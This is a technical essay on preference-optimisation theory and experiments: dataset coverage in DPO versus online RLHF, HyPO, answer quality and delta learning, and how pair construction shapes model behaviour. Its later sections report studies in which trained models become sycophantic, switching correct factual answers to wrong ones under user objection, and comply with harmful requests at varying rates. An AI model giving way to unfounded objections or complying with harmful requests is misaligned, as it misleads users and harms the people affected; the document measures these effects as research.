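A language model can give an enormous number of answers, and training on a preference pair can change the probabilities of those outside the pair. Theorists study this problem in terms of the dataset's coverage. Methods differ in the coverage they need, which is one of the main theoretical explanations for why online methods often beat offline ones that start from the same pairs.

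### One comparison and three answers

Suppose the prompt about dough that won't rise has only three possible answers. A advises the user to bake the dough anyway, B explains how to test the yeast, and C is a detailed recipe for turning the dough into flatbread. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The dataset compares only A and B, and B wins 80% of the comparisons.

With β at 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward of B exceeds that of A by log 4, because σ(log 4) is 0.8. The odds of B against A therefore have to rise fourfold, from 0.6 to 2.4. The loss contains no term for C, so any policy with that ratio minimises it. Two such policies are P = (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) and Q = (0.05, 0.12, 0.83). Both have a loss of about 0.50, but P gives the flatbread recipe 15% of the time and Q 83%.

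Their KL divergences from the reference model are very different:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.25\log\tfrac{0.25}{0.5} + 0.60\log\tfrac{0.60}{0.3} + 0.15\log\tfrac{0.15}{0.2} \approx 0.20$$

The same sum for Q is about 0.96. To estimate it, a training program has to draw answers from the policy itself. An online method training Q would draw C about five times in six. With β at 1, it would subtract log(0.83/0.2), or 1.42, from the reward each time. DPO uses only the answers in the dataset, so it never draws C and cannot distinguish P from Q.

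However, the penalty does not make P correct. P is the optimum of the KL-penalised goal if C's true reward is 0.41 higher than A's. Q is the optimum if C's true reward is 3.73 higher than A's, and labellers would then prefer the flatbread recipe to the yeast advice 91% of the time. Both possibilities fit the recorded comparisons perfectly. An online method needs a score for C before it can choose between P and Q, and its reward model must infer that score from comparisons of A and B.

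### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned the difference between P and Q into a set of theorems. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a single number C_glo such that every possible policy π satisfies

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

The reference model appears in the denominator because Song and colleagues assume that the answers in the pairs come from it. In the dough example, the rarest answer has a reference probability of 0.2, so C_glo is 5, and a large enough sample from the reference model would include C. The gap in the example can arise only if the sample is small or the answers come from another source. C_glo is far larger for real answers. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C_glo is 10³⁰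 or more.

Local KL-ball coverage applies the same limit only to policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε_kl. The resulting number can be much smaller than C_glo because it excludes policies further from the reference model.

Song and colleagues show that DPO needs the global condition even when its implicit rewards match the true rewards closely, with an average squared error of at most ε on answers drawn from the reference model. If global coverage fails, at least one policy that meets this error bound has a KL-penalised score of minus infinity. Their example has three answers, and the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. The policy's implicit reward for each of the other two is √ε too low, which multiplies their optimal probabilities by e^(−√ε/β). The rest of the probability goes to the third answer. If √ε is 0.1, that is about 10% when β is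 1 and 63% when β is 0.1, a common setting for DPO.

The penalty is infinite only if the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer does not normally do. If the probability were 10⁻²⁰ and the trained policy raised it to one half, that answer would add about 23 to the KL divergence, which is large but finite. The proposition also shows only that such a policy exists, so gradient descent may never reach it. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO and conjecture that other offline methods of this kind share the weakness.

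Their guarantee for online RLHF rests on two further assumptions. The reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, and training finds the best policy for those scores. The best policy must do at least as well on the penalised goal as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its average score can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R′, so its KL divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β. Coverage within that distance is then enough. With the same error ε on answers from the reference model, the losses relative to the optimal policy are of the order

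$$\text{DPO: } C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{online RLHF: } C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \quad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}} = \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The bound for RLHF is never worse than the bound for DPO and can be far better, but much of the difference comes from the limit on the scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unlimited scores could lead RLHF to the same bad answer, and they defend the limit by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. The RLHF bound can also be very loose. When R′ is 1 and β is 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of up to 20, at which a policy could give an answer nearly 500 million times its reference probability.

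Other offline methods can work with less coverage than plain DPO needs. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage from single-policy coverage, under which a method is guaranteed to do at least as well as any one policy that the data cover well. Methods typically need all-policy coverage, the stronger condition, when they have no protection against overrating unseen answers. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses a single-policy guarantee for RPO, an offline method that adds an imitation loss to the preference loss. In the dough example, imitating the recorded answers favours (0.29, 0.71, 0) among all policies with the ratio 2.4. This gives the flatbread recipe zero probability, as if it were bad, until somebody has judged it. The failure that Song and colleagues describe therefore comes more from particular losses than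 from offline learning in general.

### HyPO: adding a penalty on the model's own answers

Song and colleagues proposed a repair that keeps DPO's loss and adds the missing KL penalty. Each update of hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs from the dataset.
2. Compute the DPO loss on them.
3. Have the current policy write new answers to prompts from the dataset. Nobody labels or scores these answers.
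4. For each new answer, compute the log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Multiply the gradient of its log-probability by this number, treated as a constant, and average over the answers to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence.
5. Change the parameters to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the KL divergence, where λ is a number the developer sets.

In the dough example, a very small λ would barely change the ratio of B to A, but it would select the tied policy closest to the reference model, about (0.22, 0.54, 0.24), with a KL divergence of 0.18. HyPO still learns nothing about whether the flatbread recipe is good, and only stops the policy from moving a lot of probability there when the data gives no reason to.

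The tests date from 2024 and used models that were small even then. For TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models three times each and used GPT-4 as judge. For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR win rate, Pythia 1.4B | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
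| TL;DR KL divergence, Pythia 1.4B | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| TL;DR win rate, Pythia 2.8B | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| TL;DR KL divergence, Pythia 2.8B | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 25.3% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| MT-Bench average | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The drop in KL divergence is large compared with the variation between runs. The win rates are less certain, particularly for the 1.4B model, where each method's score had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across the three runs. When Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five passes over the data, HyPO also kept it closer to the reference model than DPO did, even though DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty.

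HyPO, like PPO, applies a KL penalty to the model's own answers, but its win rates on TL;DR remained below published results for PPO. The penalty is therefore probably not PPO's only advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately trained reward model may also generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

### Whether an absent answer can change its probability

Pan and colleagues reach a seemingly different conclusion about absent answers. According to their Theorem 4.1, if a good answer never appears in the comparisons, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss does not change its probability. In the dough example, C would stay at 0.2 throughout training, so training could produce neither P nor Q.

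The proof assumes that a gradient step can change each answer's log-ratio separately. Under this assumption, C's log-ratio does not change, because the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero. The proof does not account for the fact that a language model's probabilities for all answers to a prompt must sum to one, or that a change in the network's parameters affects many answers at once.

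The first omission alone makes the theorem false as stated. To raise the odds of B over A fourfold by equal and opposite steps, training would have to halve A's probability and double B's. With C unchanged, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.25, 0.60 and 0.20, which sum to 1.05 instead of 1.

A more careful calculation gives each answer its own logit, a score that the model converts into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total. The DPO gradient raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. The resulting probabilities are 0.238 for A, 0.571 for B and 0.190 for C. C's probability first rises to 0.205 while B is less likely than A, then falls once B overtakes A.

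Whether C's probability rises or falls depends on the reference model. If the model had given A a probability of 0.7 and B only 0.1, the same labels would have raised C from 0.2 to 0.267. Lowering the probability of a common answer frees more than the rare winner takes up, and part of the difference goes to the unseen answer.

In a network with shared parameters, even C's logit can move. To a first approximation, one gradient step of size α on a pair with margin *m* changes the log-probability of any answer *y* by

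$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \alpha\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is positive when two directions in parameter space broadly agree. An unseen answer becomes more likely if the parameter changes that favour it resemble those that favour the winner over the loser. Pan and colleagues are right that the loss gives no direct signal about such an answer. Their advice to include good answers in the dataset still holds despite this correction, because a developer has little control over indirect effects.

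### Extrapolating to better answers

Because answers share parameters, DPO can learn to prefer an answer better than any in its data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, each described by two features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Labellers compare only the first two, but the second lies halfway between the other two, so a model that learns to prefer the second to the first also learns to prefer the third to both. The paper prints the reward weights as 10 and 1, which makes the third answer the worst of the three. The argument works only if the weights are swapped, which makes the third answer the best.

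The same features fit the dough example if they measure practical detail. The advice to bake anyway has almost none, the yeast advice has some, and the flatbread recipe has the most. DPO at β = 1 then ends at about (0.10, 0.24, 0.65). The ratio of B to A is again 2.4, but B is less likely than it was before training, even though labellers chose it 80% of the time. Some of the probability has gone to answers outside the data, which may explain why the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers often fall together in DPO.

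Song and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 100 answers, each described by 16 numbers. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from 50 of the answers, excluding the best one. Both DPO and an online method made the best answer more likely, while the average chosen answer became less likely. In a second simulation, they trained DPO on comparisons of only half of 500 answers and treated each answer as unrelated to the others. The average probability of the unseen half rose, although those answers were no better on average than the rest. Extrapolation thus helps when the features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones also predict quality outside the data. DPO would have raised the flatbread recipe's probability to 65% even if labellers would have found the recipe tiresome.

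Online methods have the same problem, because they usually train their reward model on the same pairs. Suppose the reward model scores answers using the same two features. It learns to score B log 4 higher than A, and extrapolates to score C log 4 higher than B. The best policy for those scores at β = 1 is (0.10, 0.24, 0.65), the same one DPO reached. Sampling the flatbread recipe thousands of times would not correct the mistake, since the reward model would give it the same score each time. Online sampling allows the KL penalty to apply to answers outside the dataset, but it adds no information about what labellers want.

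*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives a further reason to think that coverage is only part of the explanation. It trains online and offline policies with the same DPO loss and regularisation, and the online policies still do better, so the penalty on the model's own samples cannot account for the gap. Adding prompts from the SFT dataset roughly tripled the data for online DPO but barely changed its win rate.

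### Labelling new answers during training

New labels on the policy's own answers do add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple way to collect them. In each round the current policy writes two answers per prompt, a labeller compares them, and a DPO update on the new pairs produces the next policy. The original reference model stays in the loss throughout. If the first round had ended at Q, 28% of the new pairs would compare the flatbread recipe with A or B, and the labels would soon show whether its 83% was justified.

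Kim and colleagues call the resulting effect coverage improvement. A large enough first batch brings the policy closer to the target, a closer policy writes answers that are more informative about the target, and the next update is therefore more accurate. They compare the number of labelled pairs that offline and on-policy learning need to bring the policy's parameters within a distance ε of the target. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers are

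$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\mathrm{on\text{-}policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where *C* measures how poorly the worst starting policy within range covers the target, and *R* limits how far away the target can be. With *C* at 1,000, *R* at 5 and ε at 0.1, offline learning needs on the order of 100,000 pairs and on-policy learning about 4,000. At very small ε both requirements grow as 1/ε², but poor coverage no longer multiplies the on-policy one. The offline figure is a lower bound for any method that learns only from answers the starting policy wrote, so a cleverer loss cannot avoid it in the worst case.

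*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes earlier work in which offline learning with a KL penalty and single-policy coverage needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the shortfall in the penalised objective. The amount of data grows with accuracy at the same rate as in the bound from Kim and colleagues, although 1/ε looks faster. They measure error as parameter distance, and near the optimum the shortfall behaves roughly like the square of that distance.

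The on-policy result still requires a first batch of about *C* pairs. If the best answers are so rare that the starting policy never writes them, no labeller can compare them. The proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features. Neither assumption holds for a real language model. Kim and colleagues nonetheless found the predicted pattern when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a separate reward model as labeller. Three rounds of on-policy DPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 45.4%, against 41.3% for three passes over fixed data.

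Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. A developer computes the fixed distribution before training so that its answers span every direction in feature space. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. However, computing the fixed distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and the language-model experiments did not include this sampler.

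*Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) gives a formula for what existing data are worth in such a mixture. It concerns reinforcement learning in general, where the learner observes rewards directly, so it carries over to preference pairs only by analogy. With N₀ offline samples and N₁ online ones, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C_1 + N_1}}$$

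where C₁ is a coverage number for the offline data. At a C₁ of 2, a dataset of 10,000 samples is worth 5,000 new ones. At a C₁ of 100, the same dataset is worth only 100. A large archive of old pairs may therefore add little if a different kind of model wrote the answers.

### How online training can lose coverage

Online training can worsen coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the average number of samples a policy needs to produce a best answer, so lower is better. The paper constructs a problem in which that number starts at six or less. REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, then makes the best answer exponentially rarer while the average reward keeps rising. Progress almost stops because the policy rarely produces the best answer and so has little chance to learn from it.

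This happens because the update to each answer's logit is proportional to the answer's current probability. Suppose a common answer has probability 0.6 and reward 0.9, a bad one has probability 0.38 and reward 0, and the best has probability 0.02 and reward 1. The common answer gains probability so quickly that the best one becomes less likely after the first small step. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this in the problem that Huang and colleagues construct. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the optimum, but a weak penalty has a strong corrective effect only after the best answer's probability has fallen almost to zero.

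This limits the guarantee for online RLHF, because Song and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy for the learned rewards. Huang and colleagues use exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor interference between answers causes the collapse. Their example is a worst case and does not show how often the problem occurs in large models.

Their remedy is to periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. Each stage can then use a strong penalty to keep the policy from moving far at once, and the policy still reaches the highest reward through a series of small moves. They prove that variants of PPO and GRPO with resets find near-optimal policies, and that the effort required depends on the starting model's coverage.

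Kim and colleagues advise against the same practice for on-policy DPO, because resets compound the effect of the rewards. Suppose A and C have a reward of 0 and B has a reward of log 4. One full round of optimisation at β = 1 gives A a probability of 26%. After three rounds with a reset between rounds, A has 2.5% and B has 96%. This is progress for Huang and colleagues, who want the policy that earns the most reward. But Kim and colleagues want the policy defined by the original KL-penalised objective, which still gives A a probability of about a quarter because a fifth of the comparisons favoured it. Resets also compound mistakes, so an answer that the reward model slightly overrates can come to dominate after enough resets.

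## The quality, source and spread of the answers

Someone building a preference dataset can buy the best answers available, use cheap ones from small models, or have the model in training write its own. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, but other experiments suggest that poor chosen answers work well if the rejected ones are worse.

### What DPO learns from two sources of answers

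Suppose that for a given prompt the chosen answers follow a distribution π_w and the rejected answers a distribution π_l. Pan and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

provided that the two answers in a pair are independent draws. Under that assumption the result follows quickly. If answers *a* and *b* meet in a pair, the probability that *a* is the chosen one is proportional to π_w(a)π_l(b), and the probability that *b* is the chosen one is proportional to π_w(b)π_l(a). The odds in favour of *a* are then the ratio π_w/π_l at *a* divided by the same ratio at *b*. This is a Bradley-Terry model with log(π_w/π_l) as the reward, even if nobody ever judged the answers.

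Pairs that somebody did judge usually break the assumption. In the earlier dough example, every pair contained the advice to bake anyway (A) and the yeast advice (B), and B won 80% of the time. B therefore makes up 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of B against A by 16, but DPO on the actual pairs multiplies them by only 4. The formula works much better for datasets in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one.

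Pan and colleagues take the formula to mean that the chosen answers limit how good the trained model can become. When the reference model writes the rejected answers, the optimal policy is exactly π_w if β is 1. But at the common setting of β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the reference model gives bad advice half the time and the source of the chosen answers gives it 40% of the time, the optimal policy gives it only 1.7% of the time, which is far better than the chosen answers. The formula also treats chosen and rejected answers alike, since doubling π_w for an answer has the same effect as halving π_l, so the case for giving priority to chosen answers has to come from experiments.

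### Experiments on chosen and rejected quality

Pan and colleagues trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, on prompts from UltraFeedback (41,633 after filtering) and Open Assistant 2 (4,603). They collected five answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and sorted them into tiers from best to worst. The results for UltraFeedback are averages of three runs. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

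| Chosen / rejected | Mean scores | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 / −8.54 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 / −8.54 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | −3.22 / −8.54 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 / −8.54 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
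| Best / low | −0.93 / −4.90 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 / −4.18 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | −0.93 / −3.22 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Better chosen answers raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points, or about 2.7 for each point of reward-model score. Worse rejected answers raised it by 2.9 points, or about 0.5 for each point of score. Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend with rejected quality. That holds for Open Assistant 2, where all four datasets with the best chosen answers scored between 19.2 and 20.9. On UltraFeedback, however, AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval scores all rose slightly with every step down in rejected quality. Good chosen answers don't guarantee improvement on every test, since training on Open Assistant 2 lowered IFEval in every configuration, from 74.3 to between 66.5 and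 72.7.

Better chosen answers also widen the gap to a fixed rejected answer, so the table alone can't separate the two effects. In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and changed the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.6 to 33.0. With a different set of chosen answers, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. Raising the mean score of the chosen answers from −5.15 to −2.98 at a nearly constant gap raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 33.0, so chosen quality clearly mattered more than the gap on this test.

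Pan and colleagues also analysed a version of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. With a small β, the DPO weighting is close to one half for every pair. The push against the rejected answers then averages out to roughly zero, because the probabilities of the policy's answers must sum to one. This leaves imitation of the chosen answers with a weak KL penalty. On UltraFeedback, this version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, against 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen answers, and the other scores differed by less than one point.

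Despite that result, rejected answers can still be useful in ordinary DPO. The best/worst dataset contains the same chosen answers, and DPO on it scored 64.8 on MMLU, 77.4 on IFEval and 62.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 61.6, 74.1 and 57.1 for SFT. Rejected answers from outside the policy seem to have added three to five points on each of these tests, though they barely changed AlpacaEval.

### Mixing in the model's own answers

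Pan and colleagues also replaced 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included an answer from the SFT model. For each affected prompt, the SFT model wrote eight answers and a reward model picked the best. If that answer scored higher than the existing chosen answer, it became the chosen answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, the SFT model's answer became the rejected answer.

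With the best chosen answers, a 10% share raised AlpacaEval from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. A 20% share did no better. With weaker chosen answers, the reported gain on AlpacaEval was only 1.9 points, from 25.8 to 27.7. This is probably too high, because the 25.8 baseline matches the low/worst result, while the mixed data used medium-quality chosen answers. Compared with the medium/worst result of 26.7, the gain is 1.0 point.

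The selection rule makes the cause of these gains hard to identify. The main text describes the new answers as rejected ones, but the published algorithm can also use them as chosen ones. If the experiments followed that algorithm, some of the improvement may come from higher-quality chosen answers rather than from the new answers being on-policy.

### Learning from the difference between weak answers

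Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. In an artificial test, they used the number of bold section headings as the measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, as the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The test shows that DPO can extrapolate far from a small, consistent difference.

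The same approach worked on ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback answers that came only from weaker models. DPO raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1.

Their main experiment started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the model Pan and colleagues used, and kept the prompts of the Tulu 3 preference mix. A small model wrote all the chosen answers, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge compared the answers, since the larger model's answer always counted as better.

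| Training pairs | Average on 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tulu 3 mix | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The best small-model dataset matched the original, although the original took its chosen answers from much stronger models and used GPT-4o to select them. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers on a five-point scale, and they averaged 3.98 in the small-model dataset and 4.44 in the original. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the small-model pairs, its labels agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave a similar average score (62.9).

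Pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models in every combination gave 21 datasets with different gaps in mean quality between chosen and rejected answers. Performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the model being trained, produced smaller gains than the gap alone would predict. Training on pairs that preferred the 72B model to the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than before. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during that training, so DPO may have been making good answers less likely in both groups.

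Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the correct ones. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of these angles for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Training on the pairs moves the student along the difference between the teachers, and a first small step helps if

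$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where *s* measures how closely the difference in the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the helpful term is about 0.10. The teachers' individual quality doesn't matter, only the difference between them. With randomly drawn teachers and more than 2,000 dimensions, *s* is usually so small that at least 90% of such pairs improve the student. Real language models share training data and habits, so their errors are less likely to be unrelated. If a larger model has a bad habit more often than a smaller one, DPO will strengthen that habit along with the skills.

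### Whether the findings conflict

The experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues found that very weak chosen answers limit the gain, and that widening an already large gap between chosen and rejected answers adds nothing. If the gaps in Pan and colleagues' data were already large enough, that would fit the small effects they measured when they swapped rejected answers. This can't be checked directly, because one team measured gaps with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's five-point scale. Even Pan and colleagues' low/worst pairs doubled the SFT model's AlpacaEval score, which is expected if the difference between answers accounts for much of the gain.

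Geng and colleagues found little further gain from chosen answers that were better than the student's own, whereas Pan and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores rose by 5.6 points when the quality of the chosen answers went from high to best. The choice of test partly explains the disagreement. Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, so a 5.6-point rise on AlpacaEval alone would raise their average by only 0.5 points.

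But the test is not the whole explanation, because answers from a 3B model produced an AlpacaEval score of 36.1. How the two teams built their pairs may also matter. In a pool sorted by score, a model's answer can be chosen for one prompt and rejected for the next, which partly cancels the differences between models. When one model always writes the chosen answer, every pair reinforces the same differences. The 72B-over-32B result also counts against ranking datasets only by the quality of their chosen answers, since its chosen answers were the strongest in the experiment. To settle the question, someone would have to train on both kinds of pairs with the same prompts and the same measure of quality.

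The gain a developer can expect from delta learning also depends on the models involved. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports changes of +0.8, +0.6 and −0.1 percentage points in three sets of comparisons, each averaged over several pairs of answer-writing models. These are far below the 6.2-point gain that Tulu-3-8B-SFT got from the best small-model pair.

### How Olmo 3 built its pairs

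The Allen Institute used both approaches for its Olmo 3 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for the 7B instruction-following model. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations.

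For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, the developers had another reason to contrast strong and weak answers. According to their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), more SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the model worse, apparently because it had already learned all it could by imitation. The same texts became useful again when the developers paired them with much worse ones.

The recipe does not automatically work on other kinds of model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model with DPO. Such a model sends each token through only some of its parts. At first DPO lowered benchmark accuracy below that of the SFT model, although the same recipe had caused no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its parts for every token. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the parts,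 DPO improved the model's answers while preserving its reasoning. The initial failure therefore came from the training set-up as much as from the data.

Blank and colleagues found a less visible drawback of the strong-over-weak pairs, which make a model more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. They took 1,000 factual questions that every model in their study answered correctly, objected to each answer in eleven ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3's SFT model switched 12% of the time, and the DPO model 32%. With only the strong-over-weak pairs, the rate was 35%. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

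The data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrects a fact, and none in which the assistant wrongly gave way. The trained model's tendency to give in to objections seems to come from the two models that wrote the answers, since Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, reduced the trained model's rate to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. One would expect this if the reward is log(π_w/π_l), which reflects every systematic difference between the sources, including those the developer never meant to reward.

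KTO, ORPO, SimPO and three other methods gave sycophancy rates at least as high as DPO's, while SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. The source of the answers also mattered for Tulu 3. Its original pairs, which came from a judged pool, slightly lowered the SFT model's rate, while strong-over-weak answers to the same prompts more than doubled it. Blank and colleagues trained only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and they measured sycophancy only as giving in to objections to multiple-choice answers.

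### Answers from one model or from many

Taking answers from many models makes the training data more varied and reduces the influence of any one model's habits. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that training a model on such answers can protect it less well against harmful requests than training it on its own. They used DPO to train six models of seven or eight billion parameters, keeping the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts but varying the source of the answers. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4o to judge which replies were fully harmful. They also ran a cruder keyword test, which counts a reply as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase. The table gives averages over the six models.

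| Chosen over rejected | Harmful (GPT-4o) | Harmful (keywords) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer over own answer | 57% | 86% |
| Larger model over own answer | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o over own answer | 54% | 77% |
| Best over worst of six similar-sized models | 28% | 63% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best over worst of eleven models | 22% | 36% |
| Best over worst of own answers | 14% | 54% |

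As judged by GPT-4o, each of the six models had the lowest rate when trained on its own answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily a linear classifier can tell chosen from rejected answers. When GPT-4o writes one answer in a pair and the trained model writes the other, the classifier separates them almost perfectly, and the DPO loss drops to nearly zero within a few steps. The model can reach that loss by learning GPT-4o's style without learning which requests to refuse. Pairs that were very hard to separate did not work best either, perhaps because they carried too little information about safety.

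This explanation is plausible but unproven. Wang and colleagues tried to remove the obvious superficial differences from one dataset with a harmful rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% after they matched relevance. The model was therefore not relying on any one of these differences alone.

A simpler explanation for the worst results, the three datasets with rates above 50%, is that the source alone determined the label, and no reward model checked whether the chosen answer was safer. If both answers refuse a request, the model can learn style from the pair but nothing about safety. It is fairer to compare the datasets in which a reward model picked both answers. There, the model's own answers gave 14% and the eleven-model pool gave 22%. The keyword test reverses that order, with 54% for the model's own answers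 and 36% for the pool. GPT-4o's verdict is probably the better measure, since a reply can be harmless without a stock refusal, but the advantage of self-written answers over a well-filtered pool is less certain than the headline result suggests.

Evidence that using a pool of models improves general ability is weak. *More is Less* claims this benefit in its abstract, but when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average accuracy varied by no more than 0.02 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their five tests were mostly multiple-choice and are a poor measure of chat ability. Geng and colleagues used a broader set of tests that included AlpacaEval, and found that pairs from two small models worked about as well as the Tulu mix, which draws on many models. The clearest benefit of a pool so far is the weaker transfer of sycophancy that Blank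 and colleagues measured.

### Choosing rare answers to keep outputs varied

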